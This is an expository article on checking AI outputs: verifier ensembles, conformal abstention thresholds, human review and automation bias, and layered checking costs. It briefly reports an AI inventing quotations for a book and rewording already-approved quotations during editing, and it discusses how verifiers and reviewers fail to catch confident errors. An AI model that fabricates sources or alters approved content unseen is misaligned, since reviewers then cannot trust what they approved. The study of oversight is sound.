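The plain average did hardly better than taking the first answer, so the gain came from choosing and weighting the verifiers. But Weaver's calculation assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, which can be far from true. The votes of Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. When several verifiers share a bias, Weaver may overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

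Iyengar later tested Weaver's published scores on up to 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-70B. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On a larger set of GPQA questions, it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from asking one randomly chosen judge. This doesn't refute the 72.1%, because the original experiment used different models and questions, but a user can't assume the same gain elsewhere.

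Calling a judge more times doesn't always help. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine judge calls instead of one call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, nine calls raised the share of problems solved by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

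Weaver's scoring also takes a lot of computation, but a smaller model can be trained to imitate its scores. One with about 400 million parameters kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. This model was trained and tested on questions from the same benchmarks, so it may need retraining for new kinds of questions.

### Getting a finer score from one judge

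*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from a single judge by averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. An ordinary judge reports only its most likely score. If it scores work from 1 to 5 and gives one piece a 60% chance of deserving a 5 and a 40% chance of deserving a 4, and another piece 90% and 10%, it reports 5 for both. The weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9, which breaks the tie. Kwok and colleagues also use a 20-point scale, average several runs, and score separately whether the work meets the specification, has the right output and is free of visible errors.

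On pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, the ordinary judge gave tied scores 26.7% of the time, and the averaged scores never tied. Breaking a tie is useful only if the better attempt usually wins. In one pair, two agents had each rewritten a slow database query, but only one had compared its results with the original's on the real database. Over 100 runs, the ordinary judge scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. The averaged 20-point score was higher for the correct attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. If coin tosses had settled the ordinary judge's ties, it would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times in total, about 21 fewer than the averaged score did.

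Comparing every pair takes much more computation as the number of candidates grows. The system therefore starts by arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing each with its two neighbours. It then compares every candidate with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

| Benchmark | Average single attempt | With selection | Perfect selection |
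|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Selection closed 38% of the gap on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench Verified. The SWE-Bench candidates came from three models, and selecting among them was only 1.4 points better than always using the best one, which scored 76.8%. On MedAgentBench, which sets tasks in a simulated medical-records system, selection raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was much weaker than some of the models it assessed, and it only read transcripts. Agent-as-a-Verifier, which runs tests, did better at the same kind of selection than a judge that read transcripts.

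Best-of-N selection always returns one of the candidate answers, even when all of them are bad. In the Weaver experiment, all 100 answers were wrong on 19% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score is high enough. The score can come from a judge, from agreement among samples or from the model itself. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right, so developers need labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps errors below a target.

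Some error targets require a system to withhold many answers even if its score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose 24 of every 100 answers are wrong and the user wants an error rate of 10% among those returned. With such a score, the system could return all 76 right answers and at most about eight wrong ones, so it must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives this minimum and gives the 15.6% figure for a large model that labels names in text. For a smaller model with a 42% error rate, the minimum is 35.6%. Real scores rank some wrong answers above right ones, so they usually require more abstention.

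Conformal methods set the threshold by comparing a new answer with the wrong answers in a labelled calibration set. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, give a general formula. With one answer per question, it is

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration questions. The system accepts the new answer if p is no greater than the user's tolerance.

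Suppose a company has 99 labelled questions and a tolerance of 5%. The five highest scores among the model's wrong answers are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88. A new answer with a score of 0.89 has four wrong answers above it, so p = 5/100 and the system accepts it. An answer that scores 0.87 has five above it, so p = 6/100 and the system withholds it. The system therefore accepts only answers that score above 0.88.

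To see why, suppose every right answer gets a score of zero and the new question is ranked by score with the 99 old ones. If the new question is of the same sort as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. A wrong answer passes only if it ranks in the top five, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds however poor the confidence score is, but a poor score makes the system withhold many right answers.

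A system doesn't always have to withhold its whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make an answer less specific until it meets the target for correctness. A system unsure that the imaginary Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931 could say that it opened in the 1930s. In their tests, the method gave guarantees of 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original output.

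### Errors among the accepted answers

The 5% in this calculation is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the system may accept an average of 50 wrong answers. That is at most about 6% of the accepted answers if it accepts 900, but up to a quarter if it accepts only 200. Most users care about the error rate among the answers they receive, which is harder to control.

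One approach puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes an earlier method, COIN, that works this way. Suppose a threshold chosen in advance accepts 60 labelled answers, one of which is wrong. The observed error rate is 1.7%, but the 95% upper bound is about 7.7%, so the threshold fails a 5% target. If it instead accepts 300 answers, six of which are wrong, the observed rate rises to 2% but the bound falls to about 3.9%, so the threshold passes. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best requires a stricter bound, because one of them may pass by luck.

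Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that lowering the threshold for accepting answers can raise or lower the error rate among accepted answers, even though it never reduces the number of wrong ones. A 5% error target requires at least 19 right answers for each wrong one. An earlier method chose the lowest threshold at which the accepted labelled answers met the target. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which this method exceeds its target, because it tends to choose a threshold where the sample's error rate is low by chance.

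Their remedy starts from a cautious threshold with a known safety margin and relaxes it by a limited amount. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and the starting threshold accepts 60% of answers with a 4% error rate. With 1,000 new labelled answers, their formula allows the threshold to move at most 40 answers further down the ranking, which raises the share accepted to roughly 64% at most, even though the starting error rate was well below the target. If the safety margin isn't known, estimating it requires a separate set of labelled answers.

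### Changing the tolerance afterwards

People often choose a tolerance after seeing the result. A user who would have accepted a 5% risk may see an answer with p = 0.01 and conclude that the risk is only 1%. This conclusion isn't justified, because the conformal guarantee applies only if the user fixed the tolerance in advance.

Suppose the model gets every question wrong, and there are again 99 calibration questions. Then p is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. A user who always adopts the value of p as the tolerance accepts every answer. We can measure how misleading the stated tolerances are by scoring each error as 1 divided by the tolerance, and everything else as 0, then averaging the scores. The average would be at most 1 if the tolerances were valid, but for this user it is about 5.2.

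Dhillon and colleagues solve the problem with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the claim under test is true. Here the claim is that the answer is wrong. Their "e-score" is the reciprocal of an e-value, so a low e-score is good. With one answer per question, and right calibration answers again counted as zero, it is

e-score = (score of the new answer + total score of the wrong calibration answers) / ((n + 1) × score of the new answer)

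The formula works with any positive score, including the estimated odds that an answer is right. Suppose the odds for the wrong calibration answers add up to 60. A new answer with a 99% estimated chance of being right has odds of 99, so its e-score is (99 + 60) / (100 × 99), or 0.016. At 95%, the odds are 19 and the e-score is 0.042. The user may look at these numbers before deciding whether 1.6% or 4.2% is acceptable.

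If the new answer is wrong, its e-value is its score divided by the average over all 100 questions. The questions are interchangeable, so this ratio averages at most 1, however the user picks the tolerance. In tests on mathematical reasoning, e-scores kept the average ratio of errors to tolerance below 1, but the ordinary p values did not. E-scores are stricter, however, so they accept fewer right answers at the same tolerance.

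The method can also score the first part of an answer separately, so a user can keep the opening steps of a solution that goes wrong later. Dhillon, Pandeva and Curth note in ERCIM News that the tolerance for error should differ between uses, since an error in a restaurant recommendation matters less than one in medical advice.

### When new questions differ from the old

All these calculations assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Statisticians call the usual form of this assumption exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new questions together would not change their statistical behaviour. The assumption fails if users start asking harder questions, the company changes its model, or someone searches for questions whose wrong answers pass the check.

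In the earlier example of mixed easy and hard questions, 105 of the 1,055 answers accepted with one attempt are wrong, so the system just meets a 10% error target. If the share of hard questions rises from 50% to 80%, the error rate among accepted answers rises to 26%, although neither the model nor the verifier has changed.

Even if the mix of questions stays the same, the average hides that about 1% of the accepted answers to easy questions are wrong, compared with 66% of those to hard questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and notes that more calibration data won't remove the difference, because the method controls only the overall rate. Calibrating each group separately helps if the system can recognise the groups and has enough labelled examples of each. But every group still contains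 easier and harder questions, so the guarantee is still an average over the group.

A guarantee that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong does not mean that the one answer someone is acting on has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. A soundness bound, by contrast, applies to each false claim separately. Many conformal guarantees also average over possible calibration sets, so a company with an unlucky set may have a threshold that is too lenient for every question it handles.

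*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does not assume that questions stay the same, and adjusts the abstention rule as feedback arrives. Its bound on the error rate approaches the target only as cases accumulate, so it offers little protection for the first few. The method also needs feedback on the answers, which may take months for a medical or legal question.

### Abstaining when the model can't defend its answer

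Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a protocol that bases abstention on questioning. The prover model chooses an answer and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system returns the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's later work on human verifiers reports several of the same runs.)

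The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier on GPQA Diamond's 198 science questions. The table compares the protocol with asking Sonnet each question eight times and returning an answer only if all eight answers match.

| Rule for returning an answer | Coverage | Precision | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 77% | 84.2% | about 3 |
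| Verifier must challenge at least once, then accepts | 65% | 89.9% | about 6 |
| All eight samples agree | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |

The verifier's decisions were informative, since the answers withheld under the first rule were right only 52.2% of the time. But agreement among samples gave higher coverage and precision than the stricter questioning, though it used two more calls. The case for questioning is stronger when the two methods are combined, because they made different mistakes. Of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed, the stricter questioning withheld eight. Requiring both methods to accept an answer gave the highest precision, with 96.3% right among the 107 questions answered (54% coverage), and took about 14 calls per question.

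A verifier's acceptance was a much weaker sign that an answer was right when the questions were too hard for the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right less often than the rest. Measuring this reversal requires knowing which answers were right, although Sedoc and colleagues describe it as a warning that requires no answer key.

With a stronger pair of models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acceptance was a useful sign of correctness overall, but this varied widely by subject. In mathematics, 76.7% of accepted answers were right, but in engineering only 31.2% were, compared with 55.6% of withheld answers. There were only 25 engineering questions, so that reversal may be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues did not calibrate a threshold for a target error rate because the benchmarks were too small to set aside enough questions for calibration. The precision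 figures are therefore not guaranteed to hold for new questions or models.

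## Review by people

When a system withholds an answer, the question often goes to a person, and many organisations also want a person to approve the answers that pass. A human reviewer has a true acceptance rate and a false acceptance rate like any other verifier, but both rates vary with what the reviewer knows, how much time they have and whether they expect to find errors.

### Four steps in a review

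Suppose an assistant asks a model to plan a colleague's business trip. The itinerary has 20 entries, and the only mistake is a train listed for a Sunday, when it doesn't run. To catch the mistake, the assistant has to keep going until they reach that entry, decide to check it, find evidence that doesn't come from the model, and judge what the evidence means.

Deciding what to check is hard because a wrong entry looks just like the others. A person unsure of a train time might put a question mark beside it, but a model gives a false time in the same format and tone as a true one. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) argues that people treat fluent, authoritative writing as a sign that the content is sound, and so feel less need to examine it. In one of its studies, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about checking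 and questioning AI output were also better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that urging people to check would improve their judgement.

The railway's timetable for that Sunday would be independent evidence, unlike the model's reasons for choosing the train. The physician Sam Ashoo (2026) points out in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that a model writes its explanations as well as its answers, so a doctor who reviews an explanation may be assessing a plausible story instead of a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

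Evidence can also be hard to judge. Ashoo writes that looking up a source is easy, but that noticing the model has ignored a study's exclusion criteria takes much longer, and that few doctors have time to work out whether the evidence as a whole supports the recommendation for a particular patient. This is harder still for people working outside their own field. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* notes that they may not know what a good answer looks like or recognise a failure.

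The least obvious difficulty is knowing when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, observes in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when something they are writing is finished. A reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. If the assistant has checked ten entries and found nothing, the itinerary may be correct, or entry 11 may list the wrong train. Finding the error creates more work. A different train could mean moving a hotel booking and a meeting, which the assistant then has to check too. Feigh cites research showing that people are less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it takes more effort.

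### The verification burden

Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that someone has partly handed to a system but is still responsible for. Feigh traces the problem to the "responsibility-authority double bind" that the cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which the automation makes the decisions in practice but a person still has to answer for them.

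In the example, the model chose the train, but the colleague stranded at the station will blame the assistant. An assistant who had compared trains would probably have seen the Sunday timetable. Someone who only reads the finished plan misses such details and remembers less of the plan. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read.

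Checking is also discouraging when the model is usually right. If one itinerary in 50 has a serious error and the assistant checks one itinerary every working day, a serious error will turn up about every ten weeks. Feigh compares this with airport security, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones because they come to assume that nothing is there. Reviewers could therefore get worse at catching a model's remaining mistakes as the model improves.

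### Experiments with wrong advice

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automation, especially under time pressure or a heavy workload. It notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

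| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong, although they had the images and could have rated them without help. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often they would miss a real product's errors.

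*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

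Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1%. The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

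The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training was not enough to prevent automation bias. Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group for comparison.

Reviewers did better in a randomised trial in cardiology. General cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified these, and that the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the false statements were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it would leave out any errors they didn't notice. Researchers can avoid that problem by planting errors, because they then know how many there are. The specialists who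 checked research reports for DeepFact accepted at least 27% of the planted errors.

These experiments could make human review look better or worse than it is in daily work. The researchers made 30% of the suggestions wrong in one study and half of them in another, and people may miss more errors when errors are rare. But a doctor with a real patient has more reason to check than a volunteer with a written case. The studies measure averages, so none of them establishes the guaranteed minimum reliability that Zhang and colleagues' protocol needs from a human verifier.

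### The false quotations in *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects our idea of truth, came out in May 2026. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of the book's quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 quotations in the book did not stand up to scrutiny. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it.

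The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. Editors and proofreaders questioned citations and caught obvious errors, such as dead links, false document identifiers and quotations with no source. Some of the errors that "read cleanly" got through because nothing about those quotations suggested that anyone needed to check them.

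Rosenbaum also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, an editor could have checked a quotation against its source and correctly approved it, and the AI could then have changed the words when asked to polish the chapter. An approval covers only the text that the reviewer saw, so a person or a program has to check the quotations in the final version against their sources again.

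This is the author's own account of one book, and it doesn't include the number of false quotations the editors caught. Still, few AI outputs will get five rounds of human review.

### When explanations help

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation of its answer improves a reviewer's decisions only to the extent that it lets the reviewer verify the answer. They judge explanations by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An explanation that only increases trust can't achieve this, because it just moves the person's accuracy closer to the AI's. That helps if the AI is more accurate than the person and does harm if it is less accurate.

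In the main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the route. A person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. The route works like the certificates that make some computations easy to check. It can only confirm that the maze has a solution, because there may be another way through even if the line crosses a wall.

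By contrast, Fok and Weld describe an AI that judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. In their example, it answers "positive" and highlights praise for the special effects near the start, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately reflect how the AI reached its answer, yet the reader has to read the whole review to find out whether the answer is right.

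The benefit of an answer that people can check is easy to calculate. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of a person working alone. If the explanation lets the person recognise every right and wrong answer, they accept the right ones and solve the other problems themselves:

team accuracy = a + (1 − a)h

If an AI is right 10% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time, the team is right 82% of the time, assuming the problems the AI gets wrong are no harder than average for the person. Even a poor AI can therefore help if the person can check its answers quickly and reliably.

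Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had worked too. The difference is large, but the first group has only five results, and the grouping depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement of which explanations count as verifiable.

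Later experiments tested the theory further. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and medical images. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
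|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Some of the gain may come from better advice, because the model was right slightly more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning, though this format kept an advantage after statistical adjustment for that difference. It had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but that comparison excludes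 the cases where the format could matter most. The study used 20 cases, and the wrong diagnoses in the first and last rows come from only five and four of them, respectively.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when its first suggestion was wrong, even though it resembles the way doctors normally reason. A list gives a radiologist more diagnoses to consider but doesn't necessarily make any of them easier to check against the image.

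Explanations seem most dangerous for people who lack the knowledge to check them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's misleading answers often left physicians' own answers unimproved or made them worse, and showing the model's reasoning in those cases did not reduce the effect. The estimates were very imprecise. Feigh cites another study in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

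All of this fits Fok and Weld's argument, and so does an earlier finding, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

### Critiques, warnings and thinking first

A critique can make the reviewer's job smaller by pointing to a particular fault, but somebody still has to check the critique. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some of the AI reviews had found faults by reading the papers' code, and one scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. One expert checked several of these points with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and said of another point that they had not gone through the code manually. A second expert thought a criticism seemed correct but had not read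 enough of the code to be certain. These are individual comments, so they don't show how common the practice was. Still, a human verdict that rests on a second model's answer may be less independent than it looks.

A warning can also help a reviewer decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red light showing the average rating from three other language models from different families.

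Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights indicated which recommendations were worth verifying, but not how to verify them. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The lights would also fail on errors that the three other models share with ChatGPT.

Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. According to Fok and Weld, this can raise accuracy, but it takes more time and effort and people like it less. They suggest it would work better with explanations people can verify, because checking would then take less effort. Without such an explanation, someone forced to think longer about a diagnosis can check it only against the case and their own knowledge.

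### Review time and workload

Many claims about the burden of review come from surveys. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. "Workslop" is AI-written work that looks professional but has little substance. *The Workslop Crisis* (Scott) cites a finding by researchers from BetterUp and Stanford that about 40% of US workers have received workslop, and that each instance takes a colleague around two hours to rework. The same research puts the cost to a company with 10,000 employees at about $9 million. The two-hour figure is self-reported rather than timed.

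People can badly misjudge whether AI saves them time. In a randomised trial that Feigh describes, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025 and timed whole tasks, so the 19% increase cannot be attributed to checking alone.

Measured times do not always show a slowdown. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and again the times cover the whole diagnosis, not just the review of the model's advice.

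*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of reviewers' workload. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

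The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how review changed for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
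| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | about 150 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 100 |

Reviewers were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but most of the additional ones got an approval without comment or no human review. A reviewer may read carefully and approve without commenting, so the record can't show how many of these approvals were careless. Automated review made up for part of the missing human review, rising from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

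The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the lost human reviews may not have been preventing many reversals. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that many defects and maintenance problems do not lead to reversals. They planted no errors, so the study measures how much people reviewed, not how well.

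Other companies show a less consistent change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share held steady from early 2024. The share for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with much stronger signs of automation, the share fell below 30%. Only about 50% of their work was reviewed even before AI agents came into use, which was already less than for other people, so AI does not explain the whole gap.

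### Accountability without the means to check

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors in the United States, declared that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. As Ashoo notes, this continues an old rule that doctors answer for decisions they base on laboratory tests and guidelines produced by others.

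The case for keeping a person accountable holds even if machines are better at checking. In the 2024 trial, the language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it, and giving physicians access to it raised their median score only from 74% to 76%. Even if a machine were also better than any doctor at catching wrong diagnoses, a patient harmed by an error would still need someone who could explain the decision, put things right and face consequences for negligence. A model can't be punished or lose a licence, so only a person can be held accountable.

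But making someone accountable for an answer doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. The quotations Rosenbaum accepted full responsibility for were still false. The Federation acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. Ashoo points out that if a doctor has to read the studies, weigh them independently and reach a conclusion before trusting the AI's recommendation, it is unclear how much work the AI has saved.

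Accountability could still make answers more dependable indirectly, because people who will be blamed for errors have a reason to check. Feigh argues that workers who remain accountable for AI-assisted output also need the time, training and authority to verify it. A programmer whose review queue has doubled has a reason to be careful but may not have enough time. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, warn that expert reviewers may resign under such conditions, leaving junior colleagues who are more willing to trust AI and approve its work quickly. The mammogram experiment gives this worry some support, because the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled.

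It therefore makes sense to hold the managers who set the workload accountable too. A hospital manager can't verify every diagnosis, but can find out how many planted errors the reviewers catch at their normal pace. If the reviewers miss too many, the manager can give them fewer cases or better evidence.

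## Combining checks and paying for them

Cheaper checks can reduce the number of cases that human reviewers see. In a layered system, programs with fixed rules settle questions with exact answers, a model judges those that need interpretation, and people decide the disputed or high-stakes cases.

Suppose a law firm's model drafts a memo that cites a court ruling to show that a tenant may withhold rent. The citation could go through three layers:

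1. A program looks up the ruling, compares the names of the parties, searches the text for the quoted words and consults a list of overturned cases. It rejects the citation if any of these tests fails.
2. A model reads the quoted passage and judges whether it supports the claim.
3. A lawyer takes over if the model is unsure or a mistake would be expensive, and decides whether the ruling applies to this tenant's lease.

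If the program can't obtain the ruling's text, the citation should go to the lawyer as unresolved instead of counting as a pass.

### Fixed rules first

Fixed rules go first partly because they take almost no compute to apply. A program also gives the same verdict for the same input, and someone can find and fix the rule behind a wrong verdict. A model asked whether a quotation appears in a document may misread the document, which adds uncertainty to a question with an exact answer. Applying the rules first also simplifies the model's task, because the model gets a real passage and one narrow question instead of a whole memo to verify.

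Meta's TestGen-LLM, which writes tests for existing software, filters its output in this way. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that 75% of the tests it wrote for Instagram compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% exercised code that the existing tests had missed. Engineers at Meta saw only tests that passed such filters, and accepted 73% of them. The filters spared the engineers most of the reading, but a test can pass all three and still be unable to detect a bug.

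Passing the easy checks is often weak evidence that an answer is right. Most of the bad citations in Jeong's biomedical study, for example, led to real papers. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes a customer whose AI agent spent five minutes documenting one module of an old COBOL program. The customer's experts skimmed the first 10 to 20 lines of the 2,500-word document, found the record layout correct and concluded that the rest probably was too. But the parts that are easy to verify are usually easy for the model to get right, so finding them correct is little evidence that the rest is.

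The article recommends writing down what each check costs, who performs it and what it proves. These are some of its checks for documentation of old software:

| Check | Performed by | Cost to build | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the document names exists in the code, and the document covers all the code | Program | Low | No invented or missing items |
| An expert confirms or corrects each business rule in one module | Person | Low | The rules in that module are right |
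| Tests based on the document run on the old system | Program and model | Medium | The system behaves as described in the tested cases |
| An expert confirms or corrects every rule, or a representative sample | Person | High | The business rules are right |
| The document matches records of the system in use | Program and person | High, plus running costs | The description also fits unusual cases that occur in practice |

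The first row is too strong if readers take it to rule out all invention, since a document can name every real item and still misdescribe what one of them does. The advice on expert review is more useful. Asking an expert to confirm or correct each rule takes about as long as asking for an opinion on 2,500 words, but gives others a result they can act on. However, the expert may not notice a rule that the AI left off the list.

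### The expected cost of a scheme

A layered system misses some errors that a full human review would catch. To decide whether the savings are worth it, we can compare the expected cost of each scheme:

expected cost = cost of checking + number of missed errors × loss from each

Suppose a company has 1,000 AI answers, of which 100 are wrong, and each missed error costs the company $200. A person charges $15 to review an answer and catches 80% of errors. A model check costs $0.10 per answer and flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. In the layered scheme, the person reviews only the answers the model flags.

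The model flags 60 wrong answers and 45 right ones. Having a person review these 105 answers costs $1,575, and the model checks cost $100. The person catches 48 of the 60 flagged errors, so 52 of the original 100 errors get through.

| Scheme | Cost of checking | Errors missed | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | 100 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| A person reviews everything | $15,000 | 20 | $4,000 | $19,000 |
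| Layered | $1,675 | 52 | $10,400 | $12,075 |

The layered scheme costs the least, even though it misses more than twice as many errors as full review. Full review becomes cheaper if each error costs more than about $416, and not checking at all is cheapest if each costs less than about $35.

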